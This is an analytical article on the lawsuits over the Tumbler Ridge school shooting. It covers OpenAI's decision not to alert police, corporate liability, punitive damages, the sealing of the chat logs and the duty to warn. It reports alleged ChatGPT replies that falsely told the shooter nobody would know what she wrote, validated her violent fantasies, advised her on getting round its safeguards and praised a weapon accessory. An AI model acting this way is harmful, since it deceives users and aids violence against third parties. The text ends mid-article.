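This should be one of the easier allegations to check, because it depends on whether the instructions existed in June 2025. OpenAI may have had both a system for catching returning users and a standard customer message explaining how to sign up again, written by people who never thought about violent users. That would be a bad mistake, but it would not make the statement about evasion a deliberate lie. It also matters whether the instructions were meant for people banned for violence or for customers who had closed their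 own accounts.

If the allegation is true, it helps the plaintiffs in a way that OpenAI's decision not to call the police does not, because courts are more willing to hold a defendant responsible for making a danger worse than for failing to stop someone else's crime. The negligent entrustment claim, however, requires that OpenAI knew or should have known whom it was letting use ChatGPT. The company says it did not know the second account was hers, so the plaintiffs will have to show that it should have known.

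### Two accounts of who decided

The plaintiffs have become more specific over time about who made the decision. In April they blamed OpenAI's executive leadership, allegedly including Altman. In September they alleged that the global affairs team under Chris Lehane had overruled the investigators and that Altman had ratified the decision. Less than three weeks later, the province alleged that Altman and other leaders had overruled the safety staff. The province relied on whistleblowers who had spoken to the *Journal*, according to Bot Mutiny's *B.C. Sues OpenAI Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). These versions are compatible, because Lehane is one of OpenAI's leaders. But the September version best supports the plaintiffs' case about motive, because it attributes the decision to the department that looks after the company's reputation.

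Lehane is a veteran political strategist. Transformer's *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight* reports that some OpenAI staff who did not know his history were stunned to read a press account of the aggressive lobbying he had guided for Silicon Valley. His reputation is not evidence of what he did in June 2025, though it makes the allegation easy to believe. Federal rules generally bar a party from using someone's character to prove how he acted on a particular occasion.

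Bond quotes the central passage from Deidre Rushlow's complaint. It states as fact that the trained threat assessors did not make the decision. It alleges, "on information and belief", that Lehane or "someone in his chain of command" made it and that Altman ratified it. The plaintiffs infer this from a more general allegation that Lehane and Altman approve decisions about whether to refer safety concerns to the police.

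Kwon called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original referral decision or that the investigators report to Lehane in any way. Kwon told NPR that the Intelligence and Investigations team and the legal department report to him, and that they set and apply the standards for referrals. He also denied that political or public relations considerations played any part.

Kwon's denial is unusually direct for a company in the middle of a lawsuit, and it would be foolish if OpenAI's own emails contradicted it, so it carries some weight. But he was not under oath, and he has a stake in the matter because he has placed the decision inside his own part of the company. In his published remarks, he did not identify who made the decision, deny that investigators had recommended calling the police, or address Altman's alleged role. He also did not rule out that someone else in global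 affairs gave an opinion, although that would be harder to reconcile with his denial that public relations played a part.

### Pleading on information and belief

People who sue companies often plead "on information and belief", meaning without first-hand knowledge, because they were not present for the company's internal discussions. In *Soo Park v. Thompson* (2017), the federal appeals court that covers California accepted such allegations where the facts are mainly in the defendant's possession, or where other known facts make the inference plausible. Rushlow's complaint arguably meets both conditions.

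A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss can disregard conclusions that the complaint doesn't support with facts, which could matter for Altman. In *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), a Pakistani man detained after the attacks of 11 September 2001 sued the US attorney general and the director of the FBI, alleging that they had known of and approved his harsh treatment because of his race and religion. The Supreme Court held that he had not alleged enough facts to make this plausible. OpenAI's lawyers could make the same argument about the claim that Altman "ratified" the decision. The plaintiffs would answer that they have described a practice of executive approval, and that employees told a newspaper about an internal dispute serious enough to reach the company's leaders.

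### The records that would settle the dispute

The chat logs cannot answer the question of who decided. The December order on sealing, which Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) describes, was about the shooter's conversations, while the answer lies in OpenAI's internal files. If the cases reach discovery, the plaintiffs will want at least these:

- the review file for the first account, with the label on the flag, the conversations that reviewers opened, their recommendation and the name of whoever closed the case;
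- messages about the account between the investigators and anyone senior to them, including anyone in global affairs;
- the written referral rules of June 2025, with any requirement for executive approval;
- organisation charts from that month, which would test Kwon's statement about reporting lines directly;
- files on other accounts that the team reviewed around the same time.

The last of these may be the most revealing. If leaders normally accepted the team's recommendations but made an exception here, the plaintiffs can ask why. Kwon's account is doubtful if global affairs routinely saw such cases. If it never saw them, the September allegation looks like a mistaken guess.

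Witnesses could provide the missing information. Lawyers can question Lehane, Kwon and the investigators under oath whether or not they are defendants. The former employees and others who spoke to the *Journal* could also testify, if the plaintiffs can identify them and persuade or compel them to appear.

Kwon said that OpenAI's legal department helps set and apply the referral standards. California law protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers when their main purpose is legal advice, so OpenAI may withhold some of the most important messages. The protection does not cover the underlying facts, so a witness may still have to say who made the decision and when. If OpenAI argues in its defense that it relied on its lawyers' advice, it will generally have to reveal that advice.

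### When an officer is personally liable

Most of the money at stake does not depend on who at OpenAI decided not to call the police. An employer is liable for its employees' negligence in the course of their work. If OpenAI had a duty to call the police and carelessly failed to, it owes compensation whether the fault was a junior reviewer's or Altman's.

In California, Altman's position at OpenAI does not by itself make him liable for the company's wrongs. A corporate officer is personally liable if he directs, authorises or takes part in the wrongful conduct, even if he was acting for the company.

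The leading case is *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986). After a burglary, a woman installed outdoor lights at her home in a Los Angeles condominium complex. The board of the owners' association ordered her to remove them. She switched them off, and that night an intruder entered her home, raped her and robbed her. The California Supreme Court let her sue the board members personally as well as the association. It held that directors can be liable if they specifically authorised or took part in the wrongful conduct, or if they knew or should have known of a hazard under their control and carelessly failed to deal with it. In either case, the plaintiff must show that an ordinarily prudent person who knew what the director knew would have acted differently.

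The case resembles Tumbler Ridge in that the harm came from a stranger's crime, not an attack by the board. But the board members had dealt with the victim's request about lighting, knew about crime in the complex and controlled the property, whereas Altman had no dealings with anyone at the school. The plaintiffs must therefore establish that the law imposed a duty towards them before his personal part in breaching it can matter.

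If it did impose one, Altman's liability depends on what he knew. If investigators' findings reached him in June 2025 and he approved the decision to stay silent, he could be liable for taking part in it. If he first heard of the account after the shooting, his title will not make him liable for the referral decision. He may also have known nothing of this user but approved a referral threshold that he should have known was dangerous. That would fit the second route in *Frances T.*, but it would be a more ambitious claim, because a general policy is much less specific than an order about the lights outside one woman's home. His apology does not settle what he knew, because he wrote that "we" did not alert the police, as a chief executive would when speaking for the company.

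### Why Altman is a defendant and Lehane is not

On the plaintiffs' own theory, Lehane looks like a more obvious person to sue than Altman, because they allege that Lehane or someone under him made the decision and that Altman merely ratified it. They probably left Lehane out because alleging that he or one of his subordinates did something does not amount to alleging that he did it, and a claim against him personally would need more. If they had sued him, he could have asked the judge to dismiss the claim on that ground, with Kwon's denial in every news story about the case.

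Altman's alleged part in the referral decision is hardly better documented than Lehane's. But the plaintiffs sued Altman in April, months before they made any public allegation about Lehane, and their claims against him also cover how OpenAI designed and sold ChatGPT. A chief executive is a far more plausible defendant on those claims than the head of public policy, although the plaintiffs would again have to show what he personally did.

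There are also tactical reasons to sue Altman. Judges sometimes protect senior executives from questioning when the executives have no special knowledge of a case and others could give the same evidence. It is harder for Altman to claim that protection as a defendant accused of approving the decision. Suing him also keeps the best-known person in the industry in the headlines, which may help a plaintiff who hopes for a settlement. Adding Lehane would probably not increase the compensation, because OpenAI would be liable for what he did in his job.

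The plaintiffs could still add Lehane as a defendant. California generally allows two years to file a personal injury claim, so the deadline for an injury on the day of the shooting would be in February 2028. For children, the two-year period usually doesn't start until they turn 18. If discovery produced an email from Lehane about the account, the lawyers could ask the judge for permission to amend the complaints.

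### Punitive damages against a company

The decision-maker's identity matters most for punitive damages. Section 3294 of California's Civil Code allows them only where the defendant is guilty of "oppression, fraud, or malice". Nobody alleges that OpenAI wanted anyone at the school to die, but malice in this statute also covers despicable conduct carried on with a willful and conscious disregard of other people's safety. The California Supreme Court explained in *Taylor v. Superior Court* (1979), a drunk-driving case, that such a defendant must have been aware of the probable dangerous consequences of his conduct and deliberately failed to avoid them.

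A company has no state of mind of its own, so the statute depends on the conduct of people senior enough to represent it. An officer, director or managing agent must have acted with malice, or authorised or ratified an employee's malicious conduct. The statute also applies if the company hired or kept a worker whom such a person knew to be unfit, but that has little bearing here. The rule protects a company from punishment for something a low-ranking employee did on his own.

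*White v. Ultramar* (1999) defined a managing agent as someone with substantial independent authority whose decisions ultimately determine corporate policy. The manager in that case ran eight convenience stores with at least 65 employees and had fired a worker for testifying on a colleague's behalf. The court held that the power to hire and fire was not enough by itself, but that this manager had enough control over how the stores operated to qualify. An OpenAI investigator who closed a single case would probably not qualify, but the head of the investigations team might if that person set the company's policy on referrals in practice.

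Lehane and Kwon would almost certainly both be senior enough to meet the rank requirement for punitive damages, so Kwon's denial helps OpenAI less than it seems to. If Kwon or another executive at his level made the decision, the plaintiffs can meet that requirement without proving anything about Lehane. OpenAI has a much better defence to punitive damages if the investigators or their immediate managers decided without consulting senior executives. That would fit Kwon's description of professionals applying a standard, but it is hard to reconcile with press reports that company leaders made the decision.

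The denial helps OpenAI more on motive. An executive who sincerely but wrongly thought the user was unlikely to attack anyone soon may have been careless, but he did not consciously disregard a probable danger. If experts told him that the user posed a credible threat to real people, and he refused to warn anyone because he feared bad publicity, a jury could well find malice. The alleged role of public relations therefore matters more to the plaintiffs than Lehane's alleged involvement.

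The closest precedent for their theory is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981). Ford's managers had gone ahead with the Pinto, a small car, without making cheap fixes to a fuel tank that crash tests had shown to be dangerous. One Pinto's tank caught fire in a collision, killing the driver, Lily Gray, and severely burning her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. The jury awarded him $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. The appeal court upheld the reduced award, finding enough evidence that senior managers had knowingly weighed lives against profits. The plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge cases would like to argue that OpenAI's managers similarly weighed lives against a share offering. Their cases differ from Grimshaw's because OpenAI's managers had a judgment about what one person might do, rather than test results about a product they were selling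 to everyone.

*Grimshaw* also shows a difficulty for the April suits. Gray's family won compensation but could not seek punitive damages, because California allows them in a wrongful death claim only if the defendant has been convicted of a felony for the killing. Relatives can usually get them only by bringing the claim the victim could have brought if they had survived, which generally requires that the victim lived at least briefly after the injury. Maya Gebala and the September plaintiffs are alive, so this limit does not apply to them. If California law governs the cases, people who left the school physically unhurt could find it easier to claim punitive damages than the parents of some of the children who died there.

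Any punitive award would also be limited in size. The US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages should be less than ten times the compensation in nearly every case, and sometimes about equal to it when the compensation is already large. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case. If the lawsuits went to 37 separate juries, each could consider the danger to the whole school when judging how badly OpenAI had behaved, but could punish it only for the harm to the plaintiff in that case. California does not let defendants insure against punitive damages, so OpenAI would have to pay any such award itself.

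## What the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT show

How bad the June 2025 decision looks depends largely on what the shooter had typed by then. The messages were not public for months, but many have since appeared, first in the magazine Mother Jones and then in court filings. They are far more explicit than anything in OpenAI's public statements.

The messages come from two accounts, and much of the coverage does not distinguish between them. OpenAI's staff reviewed the first account, so what the shooter wrote there is relevant to whether the staff should have called the police. Messages from the second account can show how ChatGPT answered someone OpenAI had already banned for violent content, but not what the reviewers knew in June 2025.

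### How the messages became public

Mark Follman, a Mother Jones journalist who has written a book about efforts to prevent mass shootings, published the first long account of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT on 24 September 2026. The Tyee, a British Columbia news site, ran a version in November, *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026). Follman quoted them at length, but The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) pointed out that he did not describe his sources. OpenAI did not respond to repeated requests for comment on the article, and Follman said in Vennavally-Rao's *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (2026) that he was still trying to get answers from the company.

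Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, had received OpenAI's letter about the case seven months before the article appeared. After it was published, his office said he had not known of the specific conversations, according to The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’* (2026).

Follman's second article appeared in November and cited several unnamed people. Joveski (2026), in *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*, summarised its main allegations, which were that ChatGPT had advised the shooter on 3D-printed weapon accessories and had joined in graphic violent fantasies during the months before the attack. Some later coverage made stronger claims. IT之家, a Chinese technology site, reported in *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) that ChatGPT had explained how to print a gun, which goes beyond the Canadian reports.

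When the articles appeared, readers had to rely on Follman's word. There is now better reason to believe him, although the evidence doesn't verify every line he published. The judge in the California cases wrote in December that media coverage had already made many of the communications public. She would probably not have written this if the published quotations didn't match the filings in front of her. OpenAI has accused the plaintiffs of quoting selectively, which is different from accusing anyone of inventing quotations.

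The amended complaints became public on 8 December. One runs to 90 pages, according to Global News' *ChatGPT allegedly wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge shooter*. The complaints are still only allegations. But a quotation from a chat log is more credible than a claim about what Chris Lehane decided, because the plaintiffs' lawyers know that OpenAI has the originals and could expose a misquotation within hours. The lawyers' descriptions of the chats, and their choice of which ones to quote, deserve more caution.

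### Before the ban

Johnson dates one conversation to spring 2025, so it took place on the shooter's first account unless she was already using two. In it, the shooter told ChatGPT that she thought about carrying out a mass-casualty attack and other kinds of violence, and that she found it satisfying to imagine herself as the perpetrator. ChatGPT allegedly answered that many people have dark thoughts they don't intend to act on.

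That is true as a general statement, and a therapist might well say it to a frightened patient. But the shooter replied that she enjoyed the thoughts and felt no shame about them, and that she sometimes considered "actually doing bad things" but hadn't. Clinicians worry more about violent fantasies that a person enjoys and returns to than about violent thoughts that distress the person. The next morning she asked about fantasies of terrorism, and according to the complaint, ChatGPT described them as valid.

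On its own, this conversation probably falls short of the referral threshold that OpenAI applied in June 2025. She named no place or date and said she had not acted. A reviewer could reasonably have found the conversation alarming without judging the threat imminent.

The shooter also asked ChatGPT whether she should carry out a shooting at West Edmonton Mall, a very large shopping centre in neighbouring Alberta, and later wrote that she was going to do it. Johnson gives no date for this exchange, but Follman reported that OpenAI closed one of her accounts because she had asked about mass killings at a famous real mall. If both refer to the same conversations, the exchange happened on her first account and was part of the reason for the ban.

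That would be awkward for OpenAI, which has defended its decision by saying that it saw no credible and imminent plan, because the account would have contained a named target and a statement of intent. The shooter also told ChatGPT at some point that she had access to firearms and enjoyed playing with explosives. If she also wrote that before the ban, the messages would have lacked only a date. OpenAI could answer that the messages about the mall read like one more fantasy among many, or that its reviewers never opened the worst of them.

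If the mall conversation took place on the second account instead, it is not evidence about OpenAI's judgment in June 2025, and the failure was that OpenAI did not notice she had returned. Nobody has yet published the date of that conversation, which may be the most important fact still missing about the chats.

ChatGPT's alleged reply in that exchange has received the most attention. When the shooter asked what would stop her, it wrote, "I'm not calling the cops. I'm not turning you in." She answered that a bot could not call the police anyway. ChatGPT agreed and added that she could tell it anything and nobody would know.

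The first part was accurate, since ChatGPT had no means of phoning anyone, but the last part was false. OpenAI's staff can read users' conversations, and in June 2025 they read at least some of hers. If the exchange came before the ban, a safety team would soon see her messages. If it came afterwards, she had good reason to know the promise of secrecy was false, because OpenAI had already banned her over what she wrote.

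The plaintiffs also quote ChatGPT's reply to the message about firearms and explosives. ChatGPT wrote that the shooter had "bridged fantasy and reality" and that this was no longer hypothetical. It described the situation as dangerous and then added that this was why the idea worked so well in her head, which sounds at least as much like admiration as a warning. The plaintiffs can cite this passage as a sign that the danger was obvious. It doesn't prove that OpenAI's staff recognized the danger, because ChatGPT wrote it and nobody has yet shown that an employee read it at the time.

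### After the ban

According to Follman's September article, some of the worst material came from the second account, where he reported that ChatGPT advised the shooter on how to avoid its own safeguards. ChatGPT also allegedly answered a question about shooting people in a crowded classroom by estimating how many a gunman might hit. According to the November article, ChatGPT called an accessory she had made for a weapon "super cute" and later suggested improvements.

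In about August 2025, by Johnson's dating, she asked whether people would idolise her after a mass shooting, and whether that would be because of her sex or the scale of the attack. She repeatedly brought up her online reputation, and ChatGPT allegedly helped her imagine it. People who study mass shooters treat a wish for fame as a familiar warning sign, so these conversations would have interested a threat assessor even if she had not mentioned a target. She also discussed a high-rise in Calgary as a possible target, but Johnson does not say when.

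The conversations seem to have continued up to the day of the attack. *Here’s what to know about revelations in latest Tumbler Ridge court documents* (Owen, 2026) lists advice that ChatGPT gave the shooter that day as one of the revelations.

Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley, who is hearing the cases, described the user in the chats as someone "who identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues". The shooter was 18 when she died, so she may have been a minor during some of these chats. It is not clear which account she was using when she gave her age. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that it was building a system to estimate users' ages and treat likely minors more cautiously. Users who say they are minors should be the easiest for such a system to identify, but the shooter may have stopped saying so by then.

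### OpenAI's figures

In its motion to dismiss, OpenAI accused the plaintiffs of "selectively" quoting and describing the conversations. It said that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Bot Mutiny dates the motion to 7 December, but IT之家 explains that OpenAI filed it weeks earlier and only the unredacted version came out that day. The earlier date fits reports from November that OpenAI was already asking the judge to end the cases.

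The complaint that the quotations are selective is partly fair. Someone who received 1,800 refusals sent at least 1,800 prompts, so the lines quoted in the press must be a tiny part of the record, and both journalists and plaintiffs' lawyers will pick the worst. To decide whether ChatGPT generally encouraged violence, a jury would need to know what its usual answers were like. It wouldn't need to know that to decide whether OpenAI should have called the police, because a message announcing an attack on a mall is just as alarming if the user spent the rest of the week asking for help with homework.

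A more basic problem is that the count of refusals comes without the total number of prompts. ChatGPT refused 72 percent of the shooter's prompts if she sent 2,500 in all, but only about 7 percent if she sent 25,000. Even the percentage wouldn't show how ChatGPT answered the dangerous prompts it did not refuse. Those answers matter most, because one detailed answer about a weapon could do more harm than many refusals could prevent.

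Refusals also add up when a user keeps trying. If, for illustration, ChatGPT refused a certain kind of request nine times out of ten and each attempt were independent, a user who asked ten times would have about a 65 percent chance of getting at least one answer, and one who asked 22 times would have about a 90 percent chance. Real attempts aren't independent, because users learn from each refusal and may do better than this. A very large number of refusals would therefore be expected whether the safeguards held or a persistent teenager wore them down, and only the replies that followed the refusals can show which happened.

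It is also unclear what OpenAI counts as a refusal. With GPT-5, released in August 2025, the company moved towards what it calls safe completions. The model is meant to give as much of an answer as is safe, often in general terms or with a suggestion to seek help, instead of simply declining. OpenAI uses the term in its description of the shooter's later conversations. If the 1,800 includes partial answers of this kind, fewer than 1,800 were outright refusals.

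The 500 recommendations of professional help raise similar doubts, because a chatbot can suggest a counsellor and continue a violent story in the same message. OpenAI had earlier cited a similar count in the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. According to his family's complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times. Both counts could be correct, but neither shows what ChatGPT told him at critical moments.

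The figures still help OpenAI somewhat. They make it hard to claim that ChatGPT agreed to everything, and a jury might see the 500 suggestions to get help as attempts to steer the shooter elsewhere. But the refusals also carry a risk for the company, because each one is a record that its own model treated a request as one it should not fulfil. Spread evenly from April 2025 to the attack, 1,800 refusals come to nearly six a day. It is reasonable to ask why OpenAI did not look more closely at someone whose requests were refused that often.

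The answer again depends on which account the refusals came from, and the published figures do not separate the two accounts. If many of the refusals came before June 2025, the reviewers could have seen a very long trail of blocked requests. If most came later, the refusals should have helped OpenAI find the second account. Even if OpenAI's check for returning users missed her, the software that flagged the first account looked for violent content and should have worked regardless of who was using the account.

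### The fall in use

The plaintiffs allege that updates to ChatGPT in autumn 2025 made it easier for the shooter to obtain violent content. OpenAI says the updates made it harder. After a run of safe completions, the shooter wrote that she disliked the newer versions and would use another AI model, and her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90 percent.

The shooter's complaint that the new model was worse is OpenAI's best evidence about the chats, because she had no reason to make the company's safety work look good. If she wanted violent content, the new model was probably giving her less of it. Comparing the responses to similar prompts before and after the update would test this.

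Her complaint about the new version helps OpenAI less with what happened before that version was released. She presumably preferred the old version, which OpenAI had been offering her for months.

The percentage is also hard to interpret without a baseline. Someone who goes from 200 messages a day to 20 has cut her use by 90 percent but is still a heavy user. Owen's report of advice on the day of the attack suggests that the shooter had not stopped altogether. If she did move to another company's chatbot, those conversations could matter a great deal to the police and to a jury deciding how much influence ChatGPT had. The RCMP said in September that every company it had asked for information about the attack had complied, but it did not name the companies.

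OpenAI is unlikely to win its motion to dismiss with any of these numbers, because at that stage the judge has to accept the plaintiffs' factual allegations. As a partial exception, when a complaint relies heavily on a document, the judge may read the whole document and not just the passages the plaintiff quoted. But in *Khoja v. Orexigen Therapeutics* (2018), the federal appeals court that covers California warned that companies were abusing this exception to introduce their own version of events early. A judge may use the full document to see what it contains, but not to settle a factual dispute against the plaintiff. Corley could therefore check a quotation against the logs, but could not yet decide whether 1,800 refusals outweigh the other replies.

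### Why the judge refused to seal the chats

The plaintiffs quoted the conversations in their amended complaints and in briefs arguing that the cases should stay in California. OpenAI and Altman asked the court to keep the conversations out of the public record, but Corley rejected most of the request on 3 December 2026.

Documents that the parties ask a judge to rely on are hard to seal, because the public has a right to see what courts decide and why. In *Kamakana v. City and County of Honolulu* (2006), the same appeals court held that anyone who wants to seal such a document must give compelling reasons supported by specific facts. OpenAI offered three reasons, and Corley found that none met this standard.

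OpenAI's first argument for sealing the chats was that the RCMP's investigation is still open. Police can have good reasons to keep evidence confidential, such as preventing witnesses from adjusting their memories to fit it. But neither the RCMP nor any other public body in British Columbia had asked for sealing, and the province, which is also suing OpenAI, opposed it. The argument would have been much stronger coming from the police than from a defendant with its own reasons for keeping the chats private.

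The company also relied on the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law that restricts when certain companies may disclose the contents of their users' messages. Congress wrote it with email and rented computer storage in mind. According to Bot Mutiny, Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT or that the company could not consent to disclosure. The consent point probably refers to the Act's exception allowing disclosure if the sender or intended recipient agrees. Unlike an email provider, OpenAI is arguably the intended recipient, because a person who types a message to ChatGPT is writing only to OpenAI's product.

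That part of the ruling will interest many people outside the case, because millions of users tell chatbots things they would not want a court to publish. But Corley held only that OpenAI had failed to prove that the Act protected these conversations. She did not rule out that it could protect other conversations with chatbots, and another company could still make the argument more successfully.

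British Columbia's privacy law was the weakest of OpenAI's three grounds for secrecy. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that Judge Corley called OpenAI's argument a "vague reference" to that law. The request had been pending for more than a month, and no person or organisation in the province had claimed a privacy interest. Corley added that a blanket order would be "particularly inappropriate" when so much of the material was already in the press. Follman's articles had therefore weakened OpenAI's case before the ruling.

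She did allow two kinds of redaction that the plaintiffs had asked for: specific guidance on making explosives or other weapons, and references to third parties, whom the plaintiffs described as living people. The first suggests that the filings contain such guidance, but it does not establish who supplied the guidance or whether it was accurate.

The plaintiffs also wanted to redact material that might involve sexual content and a minor, but Corley refused. She wrote that ChatGPT's replies to a self-described minor with mental health problems, including its alleged responses to requests for violent sexual fantasies, were a central issue in the cases. She ruled only on what the public may read and made no finding on whether ChatGPT caused any harm or OpenAI did anything wrong.

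### The complete logs

The most useful document, the complete chat logs, is still not public. The province attached the logs to its complaint as Exhibit 1, and Corley excluded them from the release on 8 December. Bot Mutiny, which links to the order, reports that the parties have seven days to discuss the logs and 14 days to file a single combined request about sealing them, so that request is due by 17 December. The Canadian Press instead reports a meeting within 14 days about a "narrowly tailored proposal" for filing the conversations about weapons under seal.

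The judge could release the logs with the weapons guidance and third parties' names removed, or seal larger parts of them. The logs should contain nearly everything missing from the public debate: the date of the mall conversation, the total number of prompts, and the replies that came after each refusal. Sealing Exhibit 1 would not deprive the plaintiffs of evidence, because the lawyers could still use the logs.

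Dow Jones, which publishes the *Wall Street Journal*, had asked to join the case to unseal records. Corley denied the request as moot because she was already ordering most of the disputed filings released. If the parties now agree to keep most of Exhibit 1 secret, Dow Jones will have a reason to ask again.

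## Whether OpenAI had a legal duty to warn

The complete logs may eventually show how much OpenAI's staff could have known about the shooter in June 2025, but OpenAI says the law did not require them to tell anyone at the time. On 18 November 2026, the company and Altman asked Judge Corley to dismiss every suit over the shooting, partly on that ground. McIntyre reported that there were 41 suits by then, including those of the province and the local school district.

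### What negligence requires

A plaintiff who sues for negligence must prove four things:

- a duty, meaning that the law required the defendant to take reasonable care to protect people in the plaintiff's position;
- a breach, meaning that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have;
- causation, meaning that the breach led to the harm;
- harm of a kind for which the law gives compensation.

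Courts consider duty before breach because a defendant with no duty does not owe damages for carelessness. A judge decides duty as a question of law, often before either side has seen the other's documents, whereas breach and causation normally go to a jury. Most public anger at OpenAI concerns breach, the company's failure to call anyone after its staff saw something alarming.

Corley could therefore accept everything the plaintiffs say about June 2025 and still dismiss their negligence claims. Their allegations have become more detailed. According to McIntyre, they claim that two employees who reviewed the account believed the user posed a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. Mark Stacey, the husband of Shannda Aviugana-Durand, alleges in his amended complaint that the company twice rejected a recommendation to refer the account to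 the RCMP, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen's Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

In its motion, OpenAI denies that Altman took part in the decision, a point Kwon had left open, and that anyone made it to protect the company's valuation or image. Those denials can't help OpenAI at this stage, but its argument about duty could. The hearing is on 11 February 2027, according to EconoTimes.

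### The rule about strangers

If California law governs the suits, the starting point is section 1714 of the state's Civil Code, which makes people responsible for injuries they cause by failing to take ordinary care. That duty covers dangers a person creates, but it does not require anyone to protect a stranger from somebody else's violence, even if giving a warning would take no effort.

The California Supreme Court applied this rule fairly strictly in *Davidson v. City of Westminster* (1982). Police officers were watching a laundromat to catch a man who had stabbed someone. They knew that Yolanda Davidson was inside, and they saw a man they took for the likely attacker go in and out. They did not warn her, and he stabbed her. The court held that the officers had no duty to her, because they had not put her in danger, promised her anything or led her to rely on them.

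That case is an obstacle to arguing that OpenAI had a duty to warn because it "knew." Knowledge makes silence look worse, but under American law it does not by itself create a duty to speak.

But someone who helped create the danger can be liable for harm that another person directly caused. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station had offered cash to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around the city. Two teenagers raced after him and forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The station was liable too, because its contest had encouraged their reckless driving.

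The Tumbler Ridge suits accuse OpenAI both of failing to protect the victims, by not alerting the police, and of creating the danger. On the second point, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged violent plans and that OpenAI told a banned user how to return. For those allegations, the plaintiffs don't need an exception to the rule that there is generally no duty to protect strangers.

The two accusations can also support each other. Under the Restatement of Torts, a summary of American law that judges often follow, a person who discovers that his own earlier act has put others at risk must take reasonable care to prevent the harm. On that reasoning, OpenAI had to act once its staff learned that ChatGPT had been contributing to a user's violent plans. The plaintiffs would need to show that the reviewers read ChatGPT's replies and not only the shooter's messages.

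OpenAI can also cite precedents. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), the federal appeals court that covers California rejected a claim by the mother of a man who had bought heroin laced with fentanyl from someone he met on an anonymous discussion site. The site had recommended groups to him and emailed him when the dealer replied, but the court found that these neutral tools had not created the danger. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), another federal appeals court held that makers of violent video games owed no duty to the students shot by a 14-year-old player at his school in Kentucky.

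Neither case fits ChatGPT well. Unlike the discussion site, which passed on other people's words, ChatGPT wrote its own. The game makers had never heard of the boy in Kentucky, but OpenAI's reviewers had looked at this user's account.

### The therapist's duty

California makes exceptions to the rule when a defendant has a "special relationship" with the victim or the dangerous person. The most famous exception arose from a 1969 killing in Berkeley. Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a University of California hospital, told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman. The therapist alerted the campus police, who questioned Poddar, found him rational and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and Poddar murdered her.

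In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court let Tatiana Tarasoff's parents sue her killer's therapists. It held that a therapist who determines, or by professional standards should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. In *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, Lior (2026) counts 29 states that now impose such a duty and 17 more that permit but do not require therapists to disclose a threat.

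Tarasoff's parents also sued the campus police, but that claim failed. The officers had learned of the threat and had spoken to Poddar, but the court held that they had no special relationship with him or with Tarasoff and therefore no duty to warn her. Much of the argument over OpenAI is about whether its investigators were more like the therapist or the officers.

OpenAI says in its motion that neither the defendants nor ChatGPT are "licensed psychotherapist[s]" under California law. Bot Mutiny quotes OpenAI's denial that it has a "special duty to warn" like that of a therapist whose patient threatens "a readily identifiable person". McIntyre reports that Stacey had already argued, in a filing of 29 October, that OpenAI did have a duty like a therapist's, because some people, the shooter among them, used ChatGPT much as they would a therapist.

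The point about licences is true but incomplete, because *Tarasoff* rested on the relationship between therapist and patient, and California's courts have since found special relationships where no therapist was involved. In *Regents of the University of California v. Superior Court* (2018), a UCLA student who had been hearing voices stabbed a classmate, Katherine Rosen, in a chemistry laboratory. The California Supreme Court held that universities have a duty to protect students from foreseeable violence during curricular activities. It considered how much one party depends on the other for protection and how much control the other has. It also said that such duties protect a limited community, not the public at large.

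OpenAI had no relationship with the people in the school, so the plaintiffs have to rely on its relationship with the shooter. Courts usually look for some power over the dangerous person, such as a prison has over an inmate or a parent over a young child. OpenAI could decide what ChatGPT said to her and whether she could use it, but it could not stop her from leaving the house. A therapist also has little power to stop a patient from leaving home, short of having the patient committed, so the difference between OpenAI's control and a therapist's may be smaller than it seems.

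The number of users is a bigger difficulty. A therapist has a few dozen patients, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, many of whom tell ChatGPT about their troubles. A special relationship with all of them would in effect create a duty to the whole world. The plaintiffs would do better to argue for a special relationship that begins only when staff review a particular account for violence.

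Stacey's comparison still fits imperfectly, because no single person at OpenAI both listened to the shooter and judged her, as a therapist does. She confided in a program, and the people who recognised the danger had never spoken to her. A court could still treat the company as a whole, since a hospital cannot escape responsibility by arguing that a nurse heard the threat and a doctor did the assessment. But that would be a new step, and OpenAI will argue that investigators reading excerpts from a stranger's account have much less to go on than a clinician.

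The company might also argue that any relationship ended when it banned her. That argument seems weak, because Poddar had stopped seeing his therapist about two months before he killed Tarasoff.

### Whether anyone could have identified the victims

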